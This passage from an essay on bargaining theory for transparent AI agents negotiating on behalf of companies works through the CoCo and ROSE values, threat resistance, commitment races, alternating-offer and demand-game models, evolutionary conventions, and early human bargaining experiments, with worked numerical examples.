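The model assumes that players must carry out their threats if talks fail, even though doing so may help nobody. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) consider enforcement a much smaller problem when two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. In their 2007 model, each player has a tiny chance of being a type that follows a preset strategy, possibly one that reacts to the other player, instead of choosing what is best for itself. A rational player can then secure almost its payoff from Nash's threat game by imitating a type that always demands that payoff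 and carries out Nash's recommended threat while waiting for agreement. With transparent agents, a company can commit more directly by writing the threat into its agent's program, where the other side can read it.

### The cooperative-competitive value

When players can pay each other in something that both value linearly, such as money, threats lead to a simpler formula. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai observe in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) that all the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, then give the same payoffs, and call this shared result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

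Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, derive it from Nash's two stages. Let *s* be the largest total payoff in the game. If the threats lead to (*d*₁, *d*₂) and the players share the gain over that point equally, player 1 gets

*d*₁ + ½(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Threats affect the division only through the difference between the disagreement payoffs, player 1's minus player 2's. Player 1 tries to maximise this difference and player 2 tries to minimise it, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. The game has a value δ, which means that player 1 can guarantee a difference of at least δ and player 2 can keep it from exceeding δ. The final payoffs are ½*s* + ½δ for player 1 and ½*s* − ½δ for player 2.

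*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) reaches the same payoffs by splitting the game into two parts. In each cell of the common-interest part, both players get the average of their original payoffs. In the zero-sum part, each player gets its original payoff minus that average.

They illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers, shown here with rounder numbers. Bob and Alice can each sell at the beach, which has 100 customers, or at the airport, which has 50. Bob earns $1 per customer and Alice earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. In every pair of payoffs, Bob's comes first.

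| Bob's place, Alice's place | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, beach | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | −25, 25 |
| Beach, airport | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Airport, beach | 50, 200 | 125, 125 | −75, 75 |
| Airport, airport | 25, 50 | 37.5, 37.5 | −12.5, 12.5 |

The best outcome in the common-interest part gives each seller 125. In the zero-sum part, Alice does better at the beach wherever Bob goes, and Bob's best reply is to go there too. This gives −25 to Bob and 25 to Alice. Adding the two parts gives Bob 100 and Alice 150. To reach these payoffs, Bob goes to the airport and earns $50, Alice goes to the beach and earns $200, and she pays him $50. The sellers never play the zero-sum part, which only determines the size of the payment.

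Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only one that meets five axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the largest total in the game.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player whose payoff is larger than the other's in every cell gets the larger value.
- **Shift invariance:** adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to its value.
- **Redundant strategies:** adding a strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
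- **Action monotonicity:** giving a player another strategy never lowers its value.

*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) relies heavily on the last axiom in its proof. Suppose Alice could sell only at the beach. She would earn at least $50 more than Bob wherever he went, so by payoff dominance and shift invariance, her value must exceed his by at least $50. The largest total is still $250, so she must get at least $150. By action monotonicity, letting her sell at the airport too can't lower her value.

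A similar argument shows that Bob must get at least 100, but it needs an extra step because confining him to the beach would reduce the largest total to 200. Kalai and Kalai first add an option that lets the players raise both payoffs equally until the total reaches its maximum, and they prove that this option doesn't change the value. The guarantees of 150 and 100 add up to the full 250, so no other division is possible.

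### Paying the owner of a harmful button

Suppose Bob now acquires a device that could do $1,000 of damage to Alice at no cost to himself. In the zero-sum part, using it raises his payoff by 500 and lowers hers by 500, so the CoCo value changes from (100, 150) to (600, −350). The sellers still work in the same places, but Alice, who earns only $200, now pays Bob $550.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this rule encourages everyone to invent worse ways of hurting each other, even if nobody means to use them. If Alice bought an equally harmful device, the threats would cancel out and the sellers would return to (100, 150), minus what they spent on the devices.

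There is a case for counting threats all the same. Kohlberg and Neyman give this example, in which player 1 chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without agreements, player 1 chooses up, which gives it more whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply is left, so the payoffs are (1, 5). But player 1 could threaten to choose down, which would leave both with nothing. The largest total is 6 and the threat reduces the difference between their payoffs to zero, so the CoCo value is (3, 3), and player 2 pays player 1 two units. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that people who negotiate can't ignore such a threat. The value also depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt player 1. If down and left gave player 1 −1 instead of 0, the CoCo value would be (2.5, 3.5).

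This is a good argument for using the value to measure bargaining power. Kohlberg and Neyman use it to estimate how much a public official's authority to grant building permits is worth in bribes. It is a weaker argument for building the value into AI agents as a common standard, because estimating how much someone can extract, as with the bribe, doesn't show that they should receive it.

The 2011 paper has a different defence, which concerns action monotonicity. An arbiter has reason to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, because the best total may depend on an option that only one player knows about. This argument applies to Bob's option to sell at the airport, which adds $50 to the best total the sellers could otherwise reach. But the axiom gives equal protection to options like his device, which the argument doesn't cover because they can only destroy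 value.

Diffractor concludes that action monotonicity is the axiom to give up, and compares the situation to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, since any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes that driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that they share the burden of swerving.

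The same thing happens in the two-plan example without payments. If agent 1 were physically unable to choose plan B, agent 2 would do best to accept plan A, and the payoffs would be (10, 1). Once agent 1 can choose plan B, agent 2 has a reason to hold out for plan B, and the Nash solution gives agent 1 only 6. An agent can reasonably give way to another that has no alternative, yet refuse to give way to one that does. The uniqueness proof doesn't account for this difference. It restricts a player to its most effective threat, derives what that player would then deserve, and applies the result to the game in which the player has other options.

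### Fallbacks that neither agent wants to leave

Diffractor's first repair changes what happens when the talks fail. In Nash's model, a player may choose a fallback that hurts itself because it expects the other to give in. Diffractor instead proposes that the agents use a correlated equilibrium as their fallback and share the surplus equally. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each agent, and neither can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Each agent would therefore want to carry out its part of the fallback if the talks failed.

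In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, this repair rules out the threat to choose down, because player 1 would rather choose up. It also rules out a harmful button that costs its owner even a cent to press. It doesn't rule out a button that is free to press, because an owner who neither gains nor loses by pressing it has no reason to disobey a recommendation to press.

The bigger difficulty, which Diffractor acknowledges, is that a game usually has many correlated equilibria. The agents would still have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback. In the two-plan example without payments, every lottery between the plans is a correlated equilibrium. All of these lotteries are already efficient, so choosing a fallback means choosing the division. If payments are allowed, using plan B as the fallback leads to (5.5, 5.5), while using plan A leads to (10, 1) because plan A leaves no surplus to share.

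### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), a solution that needs no agreed fallback. It is easiest to understand when only one agent acts.

Suppose that payments are allowed and agent 2 picks the plan for both agents, while agent 1 can only pay. Without a deal, agent 2 would pick plan B and get 4. Plan A has a larger total payoff, 11 compared with 8. Under the ROSE value, agent 1 pays 3 units to agent 2, just enough to make plan A as good for agent 2 as plan B. The final payoffs are 7 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. In general, the agent that acts gets the most it could get without a deal, and the agent that pays keeps the rest.

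An equal split of the extra 3 units would let threats affect the division again, even though it might look fairer. Suppose agent 2 had a plan C that was worth 4.01 to itself and −1,000 to agent 1. Plan C would be agent 2's honest first choice, by a tiny margin. If the agents shared the gains over plan C equally, agent 2 would end up with about 507.5, whereas the ROSE value gives it 4.01.

In this one-sided case, Diffractor proves that no other outcome meets five conditions. The outcome must be efficient, and each agent must get at least what it can guarantee itself. Adding redundant actions must change nothing, and new actions must never lower the payoff of the agent that acts. The fifth condition is threat resistance, which requires that costless buttons for destroying payoffs make no difference. The proof can be followed in the example:

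1. Suppose agent 2 can choose only between plan A, which pays (10, 1), and a special option that pays (7, 4). Agent 2 can guarantee itself 4, and agent 1 gets at least 7 whatever happens. The largest total is 11, so the outcome must be (7, 4).
2. Give agent 2 costless buttons that destroy any amount of either agent's payoff. By threat resistance, the outcome stays the same.
3. Add plan B, which pays (4, 4). Agent 2 could already produce these payoffs by choosing the special option and destroying 3 units of agent 1's payoff. Plan B is therefore redundant, and the outcome stays the same.
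4. Remove the buttons and the special option, which leaves the original choice between plans A and B. Losing options can't raise agent 2's payoff above 4, and plan B still guarantees it 4. It therefore gets exactly 4, and by efficiency agent 1 gets the other 7.

When both agents act, Diffractor imagines that one of them has the initiative and fixes its action first. This agent assumes that the other will choose its own best reply. It then pays the other just enough to switch to the reply with the largest total, and claims the rest. The second agent accepts that claim but proposes that they play the outcome with the largest total in the whole game, and it takes everything above the first agent's claim. Each agent's ROSE value is the average of what it gets in the two possible orders.

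If agent 1 has the initiative in the two-plan example with payments, it fixes plan A. Agent 2's best reply is plan A too, so the payoffs are (10, 1). If agent 2 has the initiative, it fixes plan B and can claim 4. The agents then switch to plan A, and agent 1 gets the remaining 7. The average is (8.5, 2.5). If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the most that each agent can claim when it has the initiative, agent 1's ROSE value is

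½*s* + ½(*E*₁ − *E*₂).

The ROSE value uses the CoCo formula with a different contest in the second term. Agents compete over how much they can claim from an opponent that looks after its own interests, rather than over the difference between their payoffs.

| Game, with payments allowed | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog sellers | 100, 150 | 75, 175 |
| Hot-dog sellers, with Bob's $1,000 device | 600, −350 | 75, 175 |
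| Kohlberg and Neyman's game | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Two-plan example | 5.5, 5.5 | 8.5, 2.5 |

Bob's device earns him nothing under the ROSE value. Using it would lower both the total and the amount Alice could get on her own by $1,000. Bob can claim the difference between these two amounts, which stays the same.

Resisting threats can favor one agent over the other, though. In the two-plan example, agent 2 gets 3 units less under the ROSE value than under the CoCo value. Its main leverage was that it could choose plan B even if agent 1 had settled on plan A, and the ROSE value gives that threat no weight because carrying it out would hurt agent 2.

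### Threats that still pay

Diffractor describes the ROSE value as threat-resistant but not threat-proof. The buttons in the proof do their damage whatever the victim does, but an agent can still profit from a conditional threat, which does damage only if the victim responds in certain ways.

In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, for instance, suppose player 1 gains a new action that works like up, except that player 2 gets only 3 from replying left. Player 2's best reply is now right, which gives it 4, so player 1 can claim 2 instead of 1 when it has the initiative. The ROSE value moves from (1, 5) to (1.5, 4.5). A harsher penalty would not gain player 1 any more, because no agent can claim more than its best payoff in the original game, which is 2 for player 1. The gain from a conditional threat is therefore limited by what the threatener could get out of the game, however much harm the threat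 would do. If both agents perfected such threats, each would get its favourite outcome whenever it had the initiative, and the result would be much like a coin flip between those two outcomes.

The two-plan example doesn't allow payments, so the agents also need a rate for converting one agent's utility into the other's. At each point on the frontier, Diffractor uses the rate at which the agents can trade payoffs there. A point is a ROSE point if calculating the ROSE value at that rate gives the same point. On this frontier, agent 1 always gives up two units for each unit agent 2 gains, and the only efficient point that qualifies is (7, 2.5), which is also the result of the fair coin.

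Making disagreement worse for the other agent doesn't change this point, so agent 1's button has no effect on it. A better disagreement payoff for agent 2 could change it by limiting what agent 1 can demand. If agent 2 had an outside offer worth 2 units, for example, it would refuse anything worse. The most agent 1 could demand would then fall from 10 to 8, and the ROSE point would move to (6, 3).

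Some games have several ROSE points. If the agents also have a third plan with payoffs (8, 3.5), the ROSE points are (7, 3.63), (8, 3.5) and (8.8, 2.5). Each is at least as good for both agents as the fair coin, but agent 1 prefers the last and agent 2 prefers the first. Diffractor suggests that the agents treat the choice among these points as a new bargaining problem, where each agent gets its lowest payoff among the points if they disagree. In this game, the second round narrows agent 1's payoff to between 7.9 and 8.35, and the third leaves a single point at about (8.17, 3.29). Diffractor has not proved that the process always works, and an agent could still block it by refusing to take part in the next round.

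### Can it be rational to carry out a threat?

These repairs discount threats that an agent would regret carrying out. A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that this depends on how the agent makes decisions. Under updateless decision theory and the related functional decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that does best overall and follows it even when a particular step leaves it worse off. In Chicken, the best policy may be to threaten to drive straight if bargaining breaks down, and to carry out that threat, because an opponent who foresees this will give way.

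According to the comment, a company could get the same effect by changing its agent's preferences. If agent 1 slightly enjoyed pressing its harmful button, pressing it would be its best response when talks failed, so a correlated equilibrium could no longer exclude the threat. The ROSE value is less vulnerable to this, since a slight preference for a harmful action earns the agent only a slightly higher payoff, as with plan C.

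But a potential victim can reason about policies as well. If agent 2's company makes it known that its agent never pays to avoid such harm, nobody has a reason to acquire the button. Threatening is the best policy against agents that give in, and refusing to give in is the best policy against agents that threaten only when they expect to gain. If each company adopts its preferred policy, agent 1 presses the button and agent 2 suffers the harm. We therefore can't determine which agent should yield by reasoning about policies, and the answer may depend on which one commits first.

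### Commitment races

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, makes expectations central to bargaining and describes adversaries who watch each other and consider what expectations their actions will create. A transparent agent creates expectations simply by having a program that the other side can read.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports the argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor benefits, because its opponent can see its commitments, which works like moving first. So if agent 2 can read agent 1 but agent 1 can't read agent 2, agent 1 can secure plan A, just as it could by publishing its program first.

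When both agents can read each other, each can recreate this advantage by binding itself before it reads the other's program. Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a probability *p* that agent 2 is still open, meaning that it will read agent 1's program and choose its best response. Otherwise, agent 2 has already bound itself to plan B. Suppose also that two open agents would agree on (6, 3).

- If agent 1 binds itself to plan A without looking, it expects 10*p*.
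- If it reads first, it gets 6 from an open agent and 4 from one bound to plan B, so it expects 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p*.

Binding is better if *p* is above ½. For agent 2, binding to plan B gives 4*p* and reading first gives 1 + 2*p*, so its threshold is also ½. If each agent thinks the other is probably still open, both bind themselves and both get nothing. Neither can avoid this by reading the other's code, because each bound itself so that it would not respond to what it reads.

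This is an example of what Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls a commitment race, a situation in which agents want to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo focuses on consequentialists, meaning agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone deliberately made its options worse. If its opponent is bound to plan A, it accepts 1 instead of 0, which makes it a tempting target for such commitments. Kokotajlo warns that agents may commit too soon, with disastrous results, and that building general AI systems that can modify themselves may create a commitment race.

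Agent 2 could remove the temptation to commit early by refusing to go along with it. Suppose agent 2's program chooses plan B whenever agent 1 has bound itself to plan A without looking. If agent 1's company knows this, it expects 0 from binding and 6 from staying open. Agent 2 doesn't have to refuse every time, because refusing an unfair demand with the right probability is enough to limit what agent 1 gains from it.

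Refusal deters the other company only if that company takes it into account before committing. An agent that binds itself without reading agent 2's program can respond only to an estimate of how many agents refuse. When *p* is 0.8, for example, agent 1 expects 5.6 from reading first. If a fifth of open agents refuse, binding still gives it more, at 6.4. If half of them refuse, binding gives it only 4. One agent's refusal therefore does little to deter binding unless refusing is already common, and until then an agent that refuses will sometimes get 0 when it could have had 1.

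*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), shows how hard it is to find a simple solution. Its author first argued that an agent could easily resist pressure from another agent's commitments by not simulating that agent until it had made its own. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and narrowed the claim to cases where two commitments overlap slightly, in which the proposed solution can keep the clash from becoming a disaster.

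Another proposal is to impose a delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. Two agents that had rushed into incompatible commitments could then back out. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the agents could end up racing again over the final decisions.

An agent also needs a way to recognise which demands to refuse. Agent 1's harmful button is an easy case, because pressing it benefits nobody and its only use is to extract a concession. Insisting on plan A is harder to classify. Agent 2 can call it a threat, because agent 1 would be accepting 0 when it could have had 4. Agent 1 can say the same of agent 2's refusal, because agent 2 would be accepting 0 when it could have had 1. If both are programmed never to give in to threats, each can see the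 other as the one making threats, and they end up with nothing. A shared rule against rewarding threats would discourage companies from building harmful buttons, but the agents can't use it to decide whether plan A is an unfair demand or, as a utilitarian would say, the right division.

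## Do models of haggling and learning lead to one division?

Nash described two ways to derive a division. One starts from axioms, and the other models the negotiation as a game and works out what self-interested players would do. If the second method always led to the same division, the two companies wouldn't have to agree on which axioms are fair. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, regard the two methods as complementary but warn that such models predict what bargainers will agree on and have little bearing on what is just.

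### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, agent 1 proposes a division and agent 2 accepts or refuses. If agent 2 refuses, it makes its own proposal one round later, and the agents keep taking turns with no time limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. At δ = 0.9, for example, a payoff of 6 is worth 5.4 if it arrives a round later.

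Rubinstein uses subgame perfection to exclude threats that an agent wouldn't want to carry out. Each agent's strategy must be a best response from every point in the game, even points that play never reaches. An agent therefore accepts any offer worth at least as much as refusing and making the next proposal.

In the two-plan example, suppose agent 1 proposes (*x*₁, *y*₁) on its turns and agent 2 proposes (*x*₂, *y*₂) on its own. Each offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless:

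*y*₁ = δ*y*₂ and *x*₂ = δ*x*₁.

Both proposals lie on the frontier, so *x*₁ + 2*y*₁ = 12 and *x*₂ + 2*y*₂ = 12. Multiplying the second equation by δ gives δ²*x*₁ + 2*y*₁ = 12δ. Subtracting this from the first gives (1 − δ²)*x*₁ = 12(1 − δ), so

*x*₁ = 12/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, agent 1 proposes about (6.32, 2.84). Agent 2 could refuse and propose (5.68, 3.16) in the next round, but 3.16 a round later is worth only 2.84 now, so agent 2 accepts at once. The formula holds when δ is at least 0.5. With less patient agents, agent 2's proposal would be limited by the end of the frontier at plan B.

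Binmore and colleagues give a short proof, due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, that no other equilibrium exists. Let *m* be the least agent 1 gets in any equilibrium when it proposes first, and let *M* be the most agent 2 gets when it proposes first. Agent 2 accepts anything worth more than δ*M*, so *m* is at least 12 − 2δ*M*. Agent 1 can refuse agent 2's offer and get at least δ*m*, so *M* is at most (12 − δ*m*)/2. Combining these two bounds shows that *m* is at least 12/(1 + δ). The same reasoning about the most agent 1 can get shows that it never gets more than 12/(1 + δ).

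As δ approaches 1, agent 1's payoff approaches 6, its payoff under the Nash solution. This happens because the two proposals always have the same product of payoffs (*x*₁*y*₁ = *x*₁δ*y*₂ = *x*₂*y*₂). They lie on either side of the frontier point with the highest product, and both approach that point as the loss from delay shrinks.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found this link to the Nash solution in two versions of the game. In one, the agents are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good. A 10% risk of breakdown has the same effect as δ = 0.9, so agent 1 again gets 6.32.

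The two versions differ when delay shrinks one agent's payoff faster than the other's. Suppose agent 1's payoff shrinks at rate ρ₁ and agent 2's at rate ρ₂. As rounds become very short, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution in which agent 1's share of the weight is ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). The agents choose plan B if agent 1's payoff shrinks twice as fast as agent 2's, and plan A if agent 2's shrinks five times as fast as agent 1's. A risk of breakdown, by contrast, affects both agents at once, so their weights stay equal.

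The result also changes if each agent loses a small fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. Agent 1 then gets plan A if it loses less than twice as much per round as agent 2, and the agents end up very close to plan B if it loses more than twice as much. A tiny change in these losses can therefore move the result from one end of the frontier to the other. When agent 1 loses exactly twice as much, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents waste time before agreeing.

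The model also changes what counts as the disagreement point. Suppose agent 2 has a rival offer worth 2. Using this as its disagreement payoff would move the Nash solution from (6, 3) to (4, 4). But if agent 2 can take the rival offer only by walking out after refusing a proposal, the agents still settle on (6, 3) when haggling loses them almost nothing, because agent 2 would rather have 3 than leave for 2. With a rival offer worth 3.5, they would settle on (5, 3.5). But if an agent can walk out after the other refuses its proposal, it can present that proposal as final, and Shaked found that several equilibria then exist.

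### Simultaneous demands

In Nash's own model of negotiation, each agent makes one final demand without knowing the other's. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff. Every point on the frontier is an equilibrium of this demand game, so the basic model does not lead to a single division.

Nash narrowed the choice by making both agents slightly unsure where the frontier lies. An agent that demands more then gets a higher payoff if the demands are compatible, but they are less likely to be compatible. In equilibrium, a 1% increase in either agent's demand must lower the probability of agreement by about 1%. Suppose this probability depends on how close *x* + 2*y* is to 12. A 1% increase in agent 1's demand adds 0.01*x* to this sum, and a 1% increase in agent 2's adds 0.02*y*. Both increases must lower the probability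 equally, so *x* = 2*y*, which holds on the frontier only at (6, 3).

At plan B, agent 1 can push for more, because a 1% increase in its demand adds 0.04 to the sum, while a 1% increase in agent 2's adds 0.08. Nash proved that, in general, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks. There can still be equilibria in which both agents ask for far too much and never agree.

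Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposes risk dominance, a principle that needs no uncertainty about the frontier. It compares two equilibria by what each player would lose if it alone switched to its strategy in the other. The equilibrium with the larger product of losses is the safer one. Suppose the agents must name the same lottery or get nothing. They would lose 6 and 3 by switching alone from (6, 3), a product of 18, and 4 each by switching alone from (4, 4), a product of 16. So (6, 3) risk-dominates (4, 4).

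The products reflect how confident each agent needs to be. Agent 1 does better by naming (6, 3) if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that agent 2 will name it too, and agent 2 needs more than a 57% chance that agent 1 will. These thresholds add up to less than 100%, so (6, 3) needs less confidence overall than (4, 4). If the agents can choose only between plans A and B, the thresholds for plan A are 29% and 80%, which add up to more than 100%, so plan B is safer.

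*A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) applies the principle to the game with separate demands. The losses there are smaller because an agent that asks for too little still gets what it asked for. If agent 1 lowers its demand from 6 to 4, it loses only 2. The products of the losses are 2 × 3 = 6 for (6, 3) and 4 × 1 = 4 for (4, 4). In both games, the outcome with the higher product of payoffs wins any such pairwise comparison, so the Nash solution beats every other point on the frontier. But the margin can be very small. Against the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, the thresholds for (6, 3) add up to 99.7%.

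### Conventions in a population

Models of learning do not assume that bargainers reason their way to an equilibrium. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), many players meet over time, and each gives the best reply to an incomplete sample of what others did before, apart from occasional mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

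Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, published the same year, applies this method to the demand game and obtains the Nash solution. In his *Conventional Contracts* (1998), the two sides must instead name the same contract or get nothing. The process then favours contracts near the middle of the frontier, and the long-run result approximates the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

To see why, suppose many companies in agent 1's position deal with many in agent 2's, and by custom they use a lottery worth (*x*, *y*). If a share *k* of agent 1's side mistakenly names plan B, companies on agent 2's side gain by switching to plan B once 4*k* exceeds (1 − *k*)*y*, or *k* exceeds *y*/(*y* + 4). Mistakes on agent 2's side can move the population towards plan A in the same way, once their share exceeds *x*/(*x* + 10). The custom is hardest to upset when these two shares are equal. That happens when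 *x*/10 = *y*/4, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition, and each share is then 40%. Under a custom of (6, 3), mistakes by 37.5% of agent 2's side would be enough to upset it.

In the demand game, large mistakes of this kind have less effect. A company that asks for *y* still gets it when its partner asks for too little, so asking for 4 is better only if *k* exceeds *y*/4, which is 75% at (6, 3). Small increases in demands are much more disruptive. If some companies on agent 1's side ask for 0.06 more, agent 2's side can risk a clash or avoid one by asking for 0.03 less. It lowers its demand once the share asking for more exceeds 0.03/*y*. If some companies on agent 2's side instead ask for 0.03 more, agent 1's side lowers its demand by 0.06 once their share exceeds 0.06/*x*. The two thresholds are equal when *x* = 2*y*, as in Nash's smoothed game, and at (6, 3) each is 1%.

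The result also depends on the kind of mistake people make. In Young's contract model, a custom changes when members of one side mistakenly accept less than they could have had. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, find this implausible because people who break with custom usually want better terms, as when an employer locks out workers who demand too much. They assume that people deviate only towards contracts that would benefit them, and the Nash solution then emerges in the contract game too.

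In one example, two sides choose among three contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to them. When deviations are random mistakes, the model selects (12, 20), which gives each side a third of its best payoff. When deviations are intentional, it selects (5, 60), which has the highest product of the two payoffs.

In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues add the possibility that people make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. This gives four kinds of behaviour and four solutions in the contract game. The payoffs below come from applying their formulas to the two-plan frontier.

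| | Mistakes in any direction | Only mistakes that ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky: 6.67, 2.67 | Nash: 6, 3 |
| Costly mistakes rarer | Logit solution: 4.83, 3.58 | Egalitarian: 4, 4 |

The solutions in the bottom row depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. If both sides make a mistake less often when it would lose them more units, then their mistake rates put their payoffs on a common scale. This explains how people who care nothing about fairness can reach an egalitarian outcome, but it doesn't justify the scale.

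To test which mistakes people make, Hwang and colleagues had 100 participants in Hong Kong play a contract game for 200 rounds without seeing the other side's payoffs. Of the 1,012 choices that weren't best replies, 83% could have been attempts to get more, and participants made such choices more often when they had less to lose. These results suggest that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run custom. But participants settled on the Nash contract in three of the five sessions and on the egalitarian contract in only one, and the sessions were too short to show which custom would last.

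In the demand game with intentional deviations, Naidu and colleagues find that the smaller group does better, because chance more easily produces a large share of deviators in a small group. If agent 1's side had twice as many companies as agent 2's, the weights would favour plan B. In Kalai's replication argument, by contrast, representing more companies strengthens an agent's claim. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, also find that the conditions for stability depend on the learning rule.

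### Transparent agents that meet once

Rubinstein's result depends on delay mattering to the agents, but two programs can exchange many offers in a second. If a company discounts the future by 5% a year and each round takes a second, δ is less than two billionths below 1. The formula then gives agent 1 almost exactly 6, but only if the agents can adjust the division equally finely. If they can set the lottery's odds only in whole percentage points, every available division is an equilibrium once δ exceeds 0.994, because an agent loses more by conceding one point than by waiting a round. Binmore and colleagues describe the same problem for a dollar divided into whole cents. They expect it to be rare in practice, but fast software makes it more likely.

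A company can also choose how patient its agent is. If agent 2 doesn't discount at all and agent 1 does, they choose plan B. Both companies therefore have a reason to build agents that don't discount. If both succeed, every point on the frontier satisfies Rubinstein's equations. A more robust source of pressure to agree is a risk of breakdown that neither company controls, such as the risk that a third company might take the project while the agents are still talking.

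But even this pressure works only if the agents can't commit to holding out for a given share. Binmore and colleagues note that such commitments would leave the division undetermined again. They set them aside because, like Schelling, they doubt that people can make them binding, but transparent agents can do so through their programs.

In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) find that multiple equilibria can also arise without commitment when the parties play another game with each other while they negotiate, as companies that already do business together might.

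For agents that can commit, Nash's demand game is the closer model. Its smoothed version assumes that both agents have the same uncertainty about which demands are compatible, but in the two-plan example the agents know the frontier exactly. They are unsure about each other's programs, but not necessarily in the same way. Designers could add noise deliberately, but they would have to agree on how much. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash 2008) gives each simulated player a number that sets how smoothly it responds to offers. Nash was surprised that giving the players different numbers unbalanced the division, and he chose matching numbers to restore the result he wanted.

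The premises of risk dominance hold up best. When two companies each submit a program that insists on one lottery, without knowing the other's choice, they are playing the game that Harsanyi and Selten's comparison describes. Risk dominance gives them a reason to choose (6, 3) when neither has any idea what the other will submit. But a company with good evidence about the other's program should act on that evidence. If agent 1's company is 70% sure that the other program insists on plan B, it does better by choosing plan B too.

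Evolutionary models don't apply to two agents that meet once, but they could apply to the companies that write the agents, if those companies copy programs that have done well elsewhere. The population then plays the contract game if its programs cooperate only when both name the same lottery, and the demand game if they accept any compatible pair of demands.

This design choice also affects whether a bad custom can change. In the contract game with random mistakes and 100 companies on each side, about 40 companies on one side would have to name the same wrong contract at once to upset the Kalai–Smorodinsky custom. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the odds are roughly 1 in 10⁵², so such a custom would in practice last indefinitely.

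In the demand game with odds in whole percentage points, a single company can be enough to move the custom. If the custom is plan B and one company on agent 1's side asks for 4.06, the other side does better to lower its demands slightly. Single companies can keep moving the custom in this way until it is close to (6, 3). If the custom is plan A, they can move it in the opposite direction, towards the same point.

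## What do bargaining experiments with people show about focal splits?

Many models of haggling and learning lead to (6, 3) in the two-plan example. People who bargain over money with the same trade-off usually choose an equal split instead, which corresponds to plan B. But what people mean by "equal" depends on what they know. When they can't talk, even a small conflict of interest can stop them from coordinating.

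Experimenters can build a focal point from the payoffs or from labels, and the choice affects what they can conclude. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to share a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Isoni and colleagues report that offers often average 40% to 50% of the sum and that responders often reject offers below 20%. Equal offers may be common because both players expect them, but players may also dislike inequality, punish unkind offers or follow a social norm of sharing.

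Labels avoid this problem. Calling one option "X" and the other "Y" doesn't change what anyone earns, and few people prefer one letter to the other. If the letters change people's choices, it is probably because people use them to guess what others will choose. Experiments with labels can therefore separate coordination from a taste for fairness. Experiments with payoff cues combine the two, so they help predict what people will agree to but not explain why.

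### Equal money, equal chances or equal chips

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male students who sat face to face and could talk freely. Ten pairs shared a dollar. Another ten also shared a dollar, but player 1 could get at most 60 cents. The last ten shared 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to player 1 and one cent to player 2. Pairs that failed to agree got none of the money.

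| What the players shared | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| $1, with player 1 limited to 60¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 37.5¢, 62.5¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| 60 chips | 60¢, 30¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 40¢ |

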